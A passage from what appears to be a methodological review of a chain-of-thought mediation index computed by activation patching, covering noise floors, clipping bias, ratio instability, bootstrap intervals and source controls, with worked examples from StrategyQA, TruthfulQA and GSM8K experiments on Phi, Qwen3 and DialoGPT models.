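In two models, the positive scores clearly cluster in a few layers. All 17 of phi-2's positive scores fall in its last three layers, whereas 17 scores placed at random across 32 layers would occupy about 13. DialoGPT-large's 14 positive scores are just as tightly clustered. At least six questions must have contributed to the scores in phi-2 and at least five in DialoGPT-large, so a single odd prompt can't explain the clustering.

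By contrast, the models with the highest means have positive scores in many layers. Phi-mini-MoE-instruct has them in every layer, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct each have them in 20. Qwen3-8B, at the other end of the table, has only one positive score, so its window can't be wider than one layer. Narrow windows thus occur mostly in models where the CoT patch seldom mattered.

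*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* offers some outside support for the idea that depth matters. It patched single states from a worked solution into a direct answer on GSM8K and found useful information concentrated in the middle and late layers. That doesn't match the early window in DialoGPT-large, although the two experiments patch in opposite directions.

In an appendix, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that small models take in the CoT in their last layers, while larger ones can do so in very early layers. Their table contains counterexamples. Most of Qwen3-1.7B's active layers are among its first nine, and the only active layer in the larger Qwen3-8B is near the end.

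### Size

The claim about size is only that scores don't rise steadily as models get larger, and one larger model with a lower score is enough to show that. The best comparison is within the Qwen3 family, where the mean scores are 0.0555 for the model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 0.0000 for the 4 billion model and 0.0014 for the 8 billion model. The two larger models differ by a single score, so this in effect compares one model that has some measured dependence with two that have almost none.

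Larger models usually store more facts. If Qwen3-8B can answer a StrategyQA question without the supplied evidence, patching that evidence does little harm. A fall in the index with size could therefore reflect more stored facts, and the same model might still depend on its reasoning for a problem those facts don't answer. Comparisons within the Phi family are harder to interpret because phi-1_5, phi-2, Phi-3.5-mini and phi-4 belong to different generations with different training.

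### Reasoning training

The evidence that reasoning training has an effect comes from one pair of models. Phi-4-mini-reasoning has a mean of 0.082, and phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, has a mean of 0.0065. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning training, but the models also differ in size and number of layers, and the smaller one may know fewer of the answers.

A fairer test would compare two versions of the same model. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a version of Phi-4-Mini with added reasoning training, which raised its score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, from 71.8 to 90.4. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) presents a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the successor to phi-4. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested neither the ordinary Phi-4-Mini nor Phi-4-reasoning, so neither pair is complete in their table.

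The Qwen3 results count against that explanation. By default, all the Qwen3 models run in a "thinking" mode, in which they write out reasoning before they answer. The Qwen Team trained the smaller ones partly on the outputs of larger models in that mode (*Qwen3 Technical Report*). Yet the 4B and 8B Qwen3 models have the two lowest scores in the table, and the highest belongs to Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, which is not a dedicated reasoning model.

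The experiment may not have drawn on what reasoning training teaches, because the prompts supplied all the text. A model could have learned to rely on its own long reasoning and still ignore a few sentences about Aristotle supplied in a prompt.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several sub-networks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that different experts may take in parts of the CoT at different depths, so that no single layer becomes a bottleneck. The scores for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct are consistent with this. More than a quarter are positive, and the positive scores average 0.46, which is lower than in most of the other models.

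Phi-mini-MoE is, however, the only mixture-of-experts model among the eleven, and an unusual one. Its developers made it by compressing a larger model, Phi-3.5-MoE, and retraining the result on 10% of the original pretraining data (*SlimMoE*, 2025). The spread of scores could come from the compression or from something else about this model. Testing Phi-3.5-MoE would show what the compression changed. Comparing Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with the ordinary Qwen3 models would test the idea in a second family.

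### TruthfulQA: a chain with no reasoning in it

For each of ten TruthfulQA questions, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues scored a true answer and a popular false one. Seventeen of the 20 scores are zero, and the other three are 0.0015, 0.0042 and 0.0092. They take this as a sign that the model looks up familiar misconceptions directly and that its chain of thought is "decorative".

But the "CoT" in these prompts is only the cue "Let's think step by step", with no reasoning after it. Patching the cue tests whether the answer depends on those five words, and it would be surprising if it did. We can't infer from the zeros whether reasoning can correct a misconception.

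The patch also differs from the one in the main experiment. It replaces the states with noise instead of with states from a no-CoT run, so the TruthfulQA and StrategyQA scores are not comparable.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues emphasise question tqa_1, where the index is 0.0092 for the false answer and 0.0015 for the true one. They call this causal evidence of rationalisation, meaning that the model works harder to justify a false answer it prefers. But in their table the true answer has a log-probability of −25.6 and the false one −46.3, so by their own measure the model preferred the true answer. On another question, tqa_5, the index is higher for the true answer.

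These log-probabilities are a poor guide to preference in any case, because a longer answer tends to score lower whatever the model "believes".

### GSM8K: high scores from an old dialogue model

The highest scores come from GSM8K. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues ran the first 20 problems in their data file on DialoGPT-large, a conversational model that predates CoT prompting. The index is 0 on five problems and reaches 0.868 on another, where the CoT patch did about 14 times as much damage as the control. The mean is 0.371, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.23 to 0.51 if we treat the 20 problems as a random sample.

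Here the supplied chain is a worked solution. DialoGPT-large almost certainly can't solve these problems alone, so the solution is its only good source for the answer. But the model can get the answer by copying the last number, without following the arithmetic.

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found that small models often copy the answer written in a solution even when the intermediate steps don't support it. Liu edited solutions to GSM8K problems that the models had solved. When Liu corrupted the other numbers but left the correct answer in place, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave the right answer every time and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did so 99% of the time. When Liu kept the intermediate steps but replaced the answer with a wrong number, accuracy fell to about 8% in both models, which usually copied the wrong number.

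Liu did not test DialoGPT-large, but copying the final number from the chain would explain its scores. Patching the whole chain removes that number along with the steps, so the index would be high even if the steps had no effect. Copying is also consistent with the model's mean of only 0.0137 on StrategyQA, where the supplied facts bear on the answer but need not contain the word "yes" or "no".

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest instead that problems needing more computation tend to have a higher index. If a low baseline log-probability indicates that a problem is hard for the model, the index should rise as that log-probability falls. The correlation across the 20 problems is −0.13, which is in the expected direction but far too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample this small. Problems with more steps also have longer solutions, so the control patch is more likely to be too small,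 which raises the index regardless of difficulty.

The "correct" field in the GSM8K data file may record whether the answer supplied to DialoGPT-large was right, rather than whether the model could solve the problem. The field has that meaning in the paper's handwritten prompts, where a prompt with the answer that Paris is the capital of Paraguay, because the names sound similar, is marked 0.

### Limitations and later work

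Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They say the small number of prompts limited their statistical power, the patterns may not carry over to other kinds of task, and the results can depend on how they define the CoT span and choose the control positions. They also announce placebo and boundary checks, which could have shown how much these choices matter, but report no results for them.

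Three of the paper's four main conclusions concern questions it also lists as future work: whether training increases reliance on the CoT, how the patterns change with model size, and whether the patterns are linked to mixture-of-experts routing. It is safer to treat these three conclusions as hypotheses.

The narrower findings are better supported. For most of these models, patching the supplied StrategyQA material seldom lowered the answer's probability more than patching elsewhere did. The exceptions in phi-2 and DialoGPT-large clustered at particular depths. On GSM8K, the answer often depended much more on the worked solution than on the control positions, though the reason is unclear.

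No one appears to have independently replicated these results. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give a public URL for their code, and rerunning it could fill in the missing Qwen3-0.6B row and show how the program handles CoT positions that have no counterpart in the shorter text.

In a later paper, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) discuss the index without calculating it. They object that a drop in performance can show that the reasoning tokens matter, but not that a particular step carries its content into the answer. They tested Qwen3-4B, the model with a CMI of 0.0000, on lookup puzzles about invented words. The model wrote its own steps, and they replaced the hidden states of one step with states that stood for a different word. At their main layer, the answer changed to the one the new word implied in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3%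 when they patched a random position.

Qwen3-1.7B reached only 54.8% at its best middle layer, so the two models rank in the opposite order from the CMI table. The tasks are very different, which may explain the reversal. These puzzles use invented words, so a model can't answer from memory, and each step supplies the word it has to look up next. A model can depend heavily on its own reasoning in these puzzles even if a supplied paragraph about Aristotle doesn't affect its answer to a question.

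## Noise, small effects and unstable ratios

On StrategyQA, most CMI scores were zero and a few were high. Real differences between questions could explain this pattern, but so could random error, because the index divides one small number by another. The error can come from numerical rounding, the random choice of control positions, the small sample of questions and, when a model writes its own chain, the random choice of words.

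### Where the noise comes from

Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format that language models commonly use. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1.0 gives a different result from adding 0.0016 and 1.0 first and then 0.0027. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same result. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of texts a graphics processor handles at once, so the same text can have slightly different hidden states in two runs.

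Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much a change of batch size shifts a model's hidden states at the end of a prompt. In BF16, the median shift was 1.3% of the states' length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% in Qwen3-8B and 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. In FP16, another 16-bit format with finer steps, the shift in Llama and Qwen was about an eighth as large. In FP32, at least 99.9% of the Llama and Qwen states did not change at all.

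The choice of control positions can matter much more. Suppose each control patch covers 30 of the 120 positions outside the chain, and one of the 120 is the token just before the answer. Patching that token causes a 2-nat drop, and patching any other causes none. Each patch has a one-in-four chance of covering the token, so the control drop should average 0.5 nats. But with only eight draws, all the patches miss the token in 10% of experiments, and three or more cover it in 32%. If the CoT drop is 0.6 nats, the index is 1 when all the patches miss and 0 when three or more cover the token, although the long-run average would give 0.09. More draws would solve this problem, and each requires one extra run.

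They would not make up for a small sample of questions. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used the first 20 StrategyQA questions in their data file rather than a random selection.

Their main experiments don't use random decoding because the prompts supply the chain. When a model writes its own chain, it can produce many different chains for the same question. Let *B* be the variance of the true scores between questions, and *W* the variance between chains for the same question. The average over *n* questions with *k* chains each has a variance of (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*. If *B* is 0.04 and *W* is 0.08, 20 questions with one chain each give a standard error of 0.077. Eight chains per question, or 160 in total, reduce it to 0.050. One chain for each of 160 questions reduces it to 0.027, so new questions are a better use of computing time when only the average matters.

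Always picking the model's most probable token does not reliably remove this noise. Khatri found that changing the batch size in BF16 changed the 20th token in 25% of texts. In FP32, none of the 5,610 texts tested per model differed at any position checked. One different token can change the rest of a chain. Yuan and colleagues ran the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition maths problems in 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. They recommend FP32 for single runs, or else several random runs with error bars.

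### Is 0.0001 nats above the rounding error?

The CMI treats a question as having no effect when its two drops sum to less than 0.0001 nats. That floor is probably high enough in FP32 but is far too low in BF16.

If a program stores its final logits in BF16, an answer token's logit of about 20 can change only in steps of 0.125, the spacing between BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. For an answer with a probability of 0.8, one step changes the log-probability by about 0.025 nats, which is 250 times the floor. The step is about 0.016 in FP16 and 0.000002 in FP32.

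Yuan and colleagues show a larger shift in practice. After identical text, two BF16 runs gave the next word "know" probabilities of 49.75% and 46.64%. The difference is 0.06 nats, about 600 times the floor. Yuan and colleagues chose this example because the two outputs differ from that word on, so typical differences will be smaller.

Some of this noise cancels out in a patching experiment. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites work from Thinking Machines Lab showing that a model gives the same result every time if the batch and the software stay the same. A patch that changes nothing would then cause a drop of exactly zero. But the no-CoT text is shorter than the with-CoT text, and a different length can also change the order in which numbers are added. The hidden states for the shared question, which should be identical in both runs, may therefore differ by rounding.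 Copying them across as a control patch could move the answer's log-probability by more than 0.0001 nats in either direction.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues don't say which number format they used. They list another floor of 0.01 for "stability checks and reporting", but don't explain how they applied it.

Measuring the noise floor is better than guessing it. An experimenter can recompute a text's hidden states at another batch size, patch them back into the same text and record the changes in log-probability. Since the patch should do nothing, the spread of those changes is the numerical noise. Mahale uses a similar rule for AI agents and doesn't count a difference as an effect if it is smaller than the variation between unaltered replays.

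### How clipping turns noise into a positive score

Suppose neither the CoT patch nor the control patches have any systematic effect. Each patch changes the answer's log-probability by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The CoT patch's effect is independent of the control patches' effects, and *s* is far enough above the floors that the floors have no effect. A good index should average zero in this case.

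The first clip sets half of the drops to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average clipped drop is *s*/√(2π), or about 0.4*s*. This average is the same for the CoT patch and the control patches, so the difference between them is still zero.

The second clip introduces the bias. When the CoT drop happens to exceed the control drop, the question gets a positive score. When it falls short, the question gets zero instead of a negative score, so nothing offsets the positive ones. If we hold the control drop at its average of 0.4*s*, the CoT drop exceeds it 35% of the time. With *x* as the CoT drop in units of *s*, and φ as the standard normal density, the mean index is

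∫ (*x* − 0.4)/(*x* + 0.4) φ(*x*) d*x*, from 0.4 to infinity, ≈ 0.13.

The result depends on how much the control drop itself varies:

| Control drop | Scores above zero | Mean CMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held at its average of 0.4*s* | 35% | 0.13 |
| Average of eight independent draws | 35% | 0.16 |
| A single draw | 38% | 0.31 |

The second row is closest to the actual procedure. The single draw does worst because its clipped control drop is zero half the time, and any positive CoT drop then gives a score of 1. Real control draws partly overlap and are not fully independent, so the mean would probably lie between the second and third rows.

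More questions would not help, because the average would converge on 0.16. Noise would also make nearly every layer look active. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call a layer active if its average score is above zero. No score is negative, so one positive score is enough. With 20 independent questions, pure noise would leave only about one layer in 5,000 inactive.

The bias shrinks if both patches also do the same real harm. When that harm averages 5*s*, the mean index under the eight-draw procedure falls to about 0.04 because the denominator is large. About half of the scores are still positive.

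These figures illustrate the formula and do not estimate the bias in the published scores. Khatri found that rounding noise had no consistent direction, which supports treating that noise as symmetric. Damage from inserting another run's states need not be symmetric or normally distributed. For most of the models tested on StrategyQA, far fewer than 35% of scores were positive, so noise of this kind cannot have dominated their results. Phi-mini-MoE-instruct is harder to judge because its scores resemble the calculated noise. About 27% of them were positive and those averaged 0.46, while the eight-draw calculation gives 35% with an average of 0.45. The resemblance may be a coincidence, and the unclipped drops would help to show whether it is.

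Clipping can also hide a real effect. Suppose four control draws lower the log-probability by 0.1 nats and four raise it by 0.1. Their signed average is zero, but clipping each draw before averaging gives a control drop of 0.05. A real CoT drop of 0.04 nats would then score zero.

### When the direct and indirect effects oppose each other

Studies of mediation often report a different ratio, the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. It works well when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. But suppose the path through the chain raises an answer's log-probability by 0.04 nats and the direct path lowers it by 0.03. If the paths don't interact, the total effect is 0.01 and the proportion mediated is 4, or 400%.

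Small errors then change the share greatly. If the indirect effect is 0.04 nats, changing the direct effect from −0.039 to −0.041 nats changes the share from 40 to −40.

Sium, Shafee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Inconsistent Mediation*, cite a 1995 simulation study by MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer, among other work, for the finding that the proportion can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and grow without limit as the total effect approaches zero. In their own simulations, they set the direct effect at 0.40 and the indirect effect at −0.38, so the true proportion was −19. Across 10,000 simulated datasets of 500 observations each, the estimates ranged from −13,785 to 24,333, with a median of −4.4.

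Sium and colleagues propose reporting two measures alongside the proportion. The mediated magnitude share is the absolute value of the indirect effect divided by the sum of the absolute values of the direct and indirect effects. The degree of suppression is the fraction of that sum that cancels out when the effects have opposite signs. For an indirect effect of 0.04 and a direct effect of −0.03, the share is 0.04/0.07 = 0.57 and the suppression is 1 − 0.01/0.07 = 0.86. In the simulations, the estimated share stayed between 0.32 and 0.64, and the true value was 0.49.

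They illustrate both measures with a programme that discouraged American high-school football players from using steroids. It reduced the players' intention to use steroids by 0.139 overall, but it also gave them more reasons to do so, and that path raised the intention by 0.042. The proportion mediated is −0.30, which cannot be a share because it is negative. The magnitude share is 0.19 and the suppression is 0.38, so the unwanted path was small but cancelled a noticeable part of the benefit.

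A bounded measure can still be misleading. If both true effects are zero and the estimates contain only noise of equal spread, the magnitude share averages 0.5, which looks like a substantial result. The CMI has a related weakness because its two drops cannot be negative. Unstable estimates therefore appear as ordinary scores between 0 and 1, rather than as absurd values such as 4 or −40 that would make the problem obvious.

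Mahale made this mistake when planning a study of AI agents, which work through a series of model calls and tool calls. The pre-registered plan was to rank steps by the size of their indirect effect divided by the size of their total effect. Mahale then constructed a step with a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.40, which gave a total effect of 0.30 and a ratio of 4/3. The plan would rank this step, whose two effects oppose each other, above a step that acts entirely through later steps, which has a ratio of exactly 1. Mahale found the flaw before collecting any live data and recorded a dated amendment instead of rewriting the plan.

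Under the amended plan, the ratio is defined only for steps where the direct and total effects have the same sign and the direct effect is no larger than the total. Mahale drops the other steps and reports their number. Cutting a ratio of 4/3 down to 1 would have made a step with opposing effects look like a pure mediator.

### A decisive step with a total effect of zero

Opposing effects can also cancel exactly. In another of Mahale's examples, an agent first retrieves a value that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and later acts on it. The action has the same value 90% of the time and the opposite value 10% of the time. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the action's value.

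In a run where the action is the opposite of the retrieved value, one is 0 and the other is 1, so the outcome is 0.5. If we change the retrieved value and replay the run with the same random draws, the action also flips and the outcome stays at 0.5. The total effect of the retrieval is therefore exactly zero, no matter how many times we repeat the experiment.

If we hold the action fixed, changing the retrieved value moves the outcome by 0.5, so the retrieval does matter in these runs. Mahale's procedure draws a new value at random, which matches the old one half the time, so the average direct effect is 0.25 in size. The total effect is also zero for two steps in the example that have no influence on the outcome, so the total effect alone can't distinguish a decisive step from an irrelevant one.

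A CoT patch could also hide effects that cancel each other out. Suppose a chain contains a correct calculation that raises the answer's log-probability by 0.5 nats and a misleading remark that lowers it by the same amount. Removing both at once would leave the log-probability unchanged, so the CoT drop would be zero. Patching the two sentences separately would reveal both effects, unless the model combines them.

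### Floors confuse "no effect" with "not measurable"

A floor keeps meaningless ratios out of the results and requires no extra computation. But the CMI replaces each of these ratios with a zero, which then enters the average as though the experiment had shown that the chain of thought made no difference.

Two models tested on 20 questions can have the same mean score of 0.15 with different results. In the first model, five questions score 0.60 and the other 15 have drops below the floor, so they count as 0. In the second, all 20 questions have large drops and score 0.15. The first model, unlike the second, shows a strong preference for the chain on every question where one could be measured.

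Mahale's program originally had the same error. It gave steps with no total effect an indirect share of 0, which implied that their influence was entirely direct when they had no influence at all. In a synthetic test, removing those steps, 80 out of 240, raised a rank correlation from 0.698 to 0.855. Mahale also discusses a step that always makes the same choice. Drawing its action again changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero however important the step is. Mahale calls this "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting how often the intervention changed the action.

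For the CMI, the equivalent would be to mark questions below the floor as missing and report their number. This leaves only the questions with large drops, so a model that depends on its chain for only a few questions could appear to depend on it for most. Readers therefore need both the average over the remaining questions and the share of questions marked missing.

Researchers can fix a minimum effect before the experiment, which leaves them less room to choose a convenient cut-off afterwards. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) does this for a patching score, defined as the fraction of the difference between two runs that disappears after a patch, clipped to between 0 and 1. The score includes only cases where the original difference exceeded a preset threshold. But the paper reports the highest score from a search over layers and positions, and this maximum averages 1.000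 in most of the models. The threshold does not correct for selecting the best result. As the paper acknowledges, the average shows that a strong route exists somewhere, not that every layer takes part.

To conclude that a chain has no meaningful effect, researchers need an estimate that is both small and precise. They could decide in advance that a CMI below 0.05 nats is negligible. A 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.02 would then support that conclusion. An interval from −0.30 to 0.40 also includes zero, but it would leave the question open because it extends well above 0.05.

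### Reporting signed differences in nats

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average control drop from the CoT drop for each question, without clipping any values, and average these differences instead of computing a ratio. Under the noise model above, this average differs from zero only by sampling error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the average difference between the CoT and control drops. The program draws questions at random, with replacement, to form a new sample of the same size. It keeps each question's CoT and control drops together and recalculates the average difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Keeping the pairs together means that a question on which every patch causes a large drop doesn't add unnecessary noise.

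*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly separates the direct and indirect effects of hints planted in questions and reports each with a 95% interval from 10,000 bootstrap samples. Readers can therefore see when the two effects oppose each other or are both close to zero.

Differences in nats are hard to compare across models because chains differ in how much they add to the answer's log-probability. The intervals may also be wide. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, 20 questions give an interval of about ±0.14. A bootstrap over questions accounts for only one source of noise unless the experimenters also repeat the control draws and, where the model writes its own chain, the decoding.

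### If a ratio is necessary

The order of averaging and dividing makes a large difference. Suppose one question has a CoT drop of 1.0 nats and a control drop of 0.9, while three others each have a CoT drop of 0.002 and a control drop of 0.0002. The index is 0.05 for the first question and 0.82 for each of the others, so the mean of the ratios is 0.63. If we average the drops before dividing, the result is 0.06.

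The ratio of means is usually more stable, because noise in individual questions largely cancels before the division. However, questions with large drops dominate it. In this example, one of the four questions almost entirely determines its value. The ratio can also become unstable when the average drops are close to zero.

Bansak (2018), in *Comparative Causal Mediation and Relaxing the Assumption of No Mediator-Outcome Confounding*, explains why ordinary confidence intervals can fail for such ratios. If the denominator could plausibly be zero, the ratio could be almost any size, and its average may not exist. A method that always produces a finite interval must then miss the true value more often than it should. Bansak recommends calculating a ratio only when its denominator differs significantly from zero, because standard methods then work approximately. This rule leaves no ratio for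 the weak effects that are often of most interest.

Fieller's method, which dates from 1954, can produce an unlimited interval when the data call for one. It tests each possible ratio *r* by asking whether the numerator minus *r* times the denominator could be zero. The interval contains every *r* that the test does not reject. If the two estimates, *N* and *D*, have independent normal errors with standard errors *a* and *b*, the condition for a 95% interval is

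(*N* − *rD*)² ≤ 1.96² × (*a*² + *r*²*b*²).

Suppose the estimated indirect effect is 0.04 and the estimated total effect is 0.01, each with a standard error of 0.01, and assume for simplicity that the errors are independent. The data are then compatible with every ratio of indirect to total effect below −3.9 or above 1.1. This range is awkward to report, but it correctly reflects how little we can learn about the ratio from the experiment. In a real mediation study, the errors would be correlated because the total effect includes the indirect effect, so the formula would need an extra term.

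Romanescu (2026), in *Optimal testing in linear models with implications for causal inference*, derives an exact distribution for the proportion mediated, which researchers can use to calculate intervals. The derivation assumes a linear model with normally distributed errors, which describes a neural network poorly. Romanescu also calls the estimate unbiased, which conflicts with Bansak's point, because a ratio whose average does not exist cannot be unbiased.

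### Normalized Logit Difference Decay

Another option is to divide every effect by one number for the whole dataset, so that no question has a tiny denominator of its own. Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD) appears to work this way. Ye, Wong and colleagues introduced it in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) to measure how much a model depends on a reasoning step. They corrupt the step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", remove all later steps and measure how far the model's confidence falls.

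They start from the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any wrong one. They divide it by *S*, the typical standard deviation of the model's logits across its whole vocabulary, averaged over uncorrupted chains. NLDD is then

100 × (scaled margin with the clean chain − scaled margin with the corrupted chain) / |scaled margin with the clean chain|.

But *S* is the same in all three terms, so it cancels, and NLDD is the fall in the margin as a percentage of that question's clean margin. If corruption cuts a margin of 10 to 7, the NLDD is 30%. If it cuts a margin of 0.125 to −3, the NLDD is 2,500%, although the fall in logits is almost the same. Ye and colleagues chose a dataset-wide *S* because scaling each question separately would exaggerate noise in low-confidence cases, but dividing by each question's clean margin reintroduces that problem.

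They exclude questions whose scaled clean margin is below 0.000001, but they ran the models in BF16, which can only represent logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. Unless their program computed the final logits at higher precision, the filter would remove little besides exact ties.

Unlike the CMI, NLDD keeps negative values. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, Gemma-2-9B had an NLDD of −52.5% (95% interval −58.0 to −46.5), which a clipped measure would have recorded as zero. The model got 99% of the puzzles right and was more confident when the chain was corrupted and cut short. A chain with no influence should give a value near zero, so the result suggests that this chain lowered the model's confidence. Ye and colleagues instead interpret the negative value as a sign that the chain is a rationalisation after the fact.

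The intervals are much wider on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B had an NLDD of 96.7% (interval 69.4% to 122.3%). This may be because some clean margins are small, but the paper doesn't report the margins.

Ye and colleagues also use NLDD to look for a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most damage on average. They place it 70–85% of the way through the chain and argue that later steps contribute little. But on PrOntoQA, corruption did the most damage at the last of 16 steps for two of the three models, so there were no later steps to discard. Because the averages are noisy, the highest one may also be at the wrong step.

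Dividing the fall in the margin by *S* alone would avoid the small denominators. If *S* is 2.5, the two falls in the earlier example become 1.2 and 1.25 instead of 30% and 2,500%. But *S* depends on tens of thousands of tokens unrelated to the answer. Two models could respond to a corrupted step in the same way and still get different scores because the logits for those tokens vary more in one model than in the other.

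## Choosing what to patch in

The control patches in the CMI change where the experimenters insert states, but the states always come from the same no-CoT run. These position controls test whether the location of the patch matters. To test whether the content of the states matters, experimenters can use a source control, which inserts different states at the same location.

A patch can pass one test and fail the other. Almost any vector inserted just before the answer may change it, while the same vectors have no effect elsewhere. That patch passes a position control but fails a source control. Conversely, a state that encodes "120" may push the model towards 120 from many positions, while a random vector does so from none. For a patch that restores a right answer, there are four possible results:

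| | Other content in the same place does less | Other content in the same place does as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same content elsewhere does less | This content matters, in this place | The place is sensitive to almost any change |
| The same content elsewhere does as much | The content works from many places | Patching anything anywhere has the effect |

### Restoring right answers in misled runs

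Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, used source controls to check a common interpretation of patching experiments. Tai tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, each on GSM8K problems that it solved with an ordinary prompt but got wrong with a misleading one. As the model began its reply to the misleading prompt, Tai replaced one layer's hidden state at the last position. The model then wrote out its solution as usual, and Tai counted the patch as successful if the final number was right.

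The replacement state normally comes from the ordinary run on the same problem. When patching it in restores the right answer, researchers may conclude that the state carried the solution into the patched run. Tai also tried patching in random numbers with the same spread as the real state, a vector of zeros, and a state from another layer of the ordinary run.

Tai proves that results from same-problem states alone cannot show that the content of those states restored the answers. Suppose that same-problem states restore 45% of the answers. This could happen in a model where random vectors would restore none, so the content must have mattered, or in one where random vectors would also restore 45%, so the particular content was not needed.

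An experimenter who patches in only same-problem states gets identical results from both models. With any fixed rule for interpreting those results, the experimenter will reach the same conclusion about both models and be wrong about one of them. Guessing at random would still be wrong at least half the time for at least one of the models. Testing more problems would make the 45% estimate more precise but wouldn't show what happens when random vectors are patched in.

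The same reasoning applies to the other controls. Results for any three sources don't fully determine the result for the fourth, so Tai uses random vectors to test content, zeros to test size, and another layer's state to test whether the layer matters. The proof is simple and assumes nothing about how networks work. It shows that evidence is missing, but doesn't show that content seldom matters.

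The argument also applies to the CMI. With only one source, even a score of 1 could mean either that the model lost the chain's content or that it received states that did not fit there. Random vectors would not distinguish between these explanations, because they remove the chain too. A better control would insert states from a second chain of the same length that reaches the same answer in different words. If those states did as much damage, the misfit would be the more likely cause.

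### Select, freeze, audit

Tai turns the proof into a procedure with three stages:

1. Select: on about 30 problems, patch in same-problem states at every other layer and at the last one. Find the band of layers that restores at least 30% of answers, and check that it also beats the other layers on problems that played no part in choosing it.
2. Freeze: fix the layer and the number of tokens to patch, and tune nothing further.
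3. Audit: on 100 different problems, patch from every source at the fixed layer and compare the results problem by problem.

Tai also sets a margin of 25 percentage points in advance. If the whole interval for the same-problem advantage over random vectors lies below this margin, Tai concludes that the particular content made no large difference. The procedure allows a 5% chance of error in selection and 15% in the audit, so up to one label in five could be wrong.

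Freezing the choice of layer matters because the layer that scores best in a small sample does so partly by chance. For Qwen with prompts that Tai labels "puzzle", the chosen layer restored 60% of 30 answers. With the layer fixed, it restored 47% of 100. The corresponding figure for Llama was 39%. When Tai split the original samples at random, the same layer was best in both halves in only 33% of splits for Qwen and 49% for Llama. Claims about a band of layers are therefore safer than claims about a single one.

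The audits gave these results, including a third case with prompts labelled "few-shot":

| Case | Same problem | Random | Zeros | Other layer | Same problem minus random (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, puzzle | 40% | 42% | 20% | 25% | −2 (−15 to 11) |
| Llama, puzzle | 45% | 42.3% | 31% | 50% | 2.7 (−6.7 to 12) |
| Llama, few-shot | 70% | 52% | 52% | 12% | 18 (8 to 28) |

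In both puzzle cases, random vectors restored about as many answers as same-problem states. Results were similar when Tai applied the Qwen patch to 50 MATH-500 problems without retuning it, with same-problem states restoring 28% and random vectors 24%.

The model could already solve every problem in the sample, but the misleading prompt had sent it the wrong way. Noise at the first token can restore the right answer, perhaps by starting the model on a different solution, which it then has up to 300 tokens to complete. Every misled run in the sample had ended in a wrong answer, so noise could only leave the answer wrong or correct it. Trying the same random vectors on misled runs that had ended correctly would show how many right answers they break.

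The intervals do not rule out a smaller role for content. In the puzzle cases, same-problem states could have an advantage of 11 or 12 points, which is about a quarter of the answers they restored. In the few-shot case they did have an advantage, although random vectors had about three-quarters of their effect. Tai treats that case as provisional because it rests on a single set of random vectors.

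### How many pairs an audit needs

Each problem in an audit gives a difference of 1 if only the same-problem state restores the answer, −1 if only the random vector does, and 0 if both or neither do. Let *d* be the distance between the true average difference and the cut-off that separates the two conclusions, and let *a* be the accepted probability of error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray. For *n* pairs, the chance that the measured average is off by more than *d* is at most 2e^(−*nd*²/2). Setting this equal to *a* and solving for *n* gives

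*n* = 2 ln(2/*a*) / *d*².

Detecting a margin of *d* = 0.10 at *a* = 0.05 takes 2 × 3.689 / 0.01, or about 738 pairs. A margin of 0.20 takes 185, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 2,950.

Tai's audits each had 100 pairs. With the more lenient *a* = 0.15, the Llama puzzle result is 0.223 from the 25-point cut-off and requires 105 pairs, so the audit was slightly too small, though Tai describes it as comfortably large enough. The few-shot result is only 0.07 from the cut-off and requires about 1,060 pairs.

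The formula is conservative, though, because it allows for the widest possible spread of differences. In practice, the average varies less because many pairs agree. The interval for Qwen was about ±13 points with 100 pairs, so about 170 pairs should narrow it to ±10.

### Turning a state away from its direction

A control can also remove the content by degrees. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, which inserts single states from a worked solution into a run that answers at once, does this by rotating the state. If *h* is the original state, the replacement is

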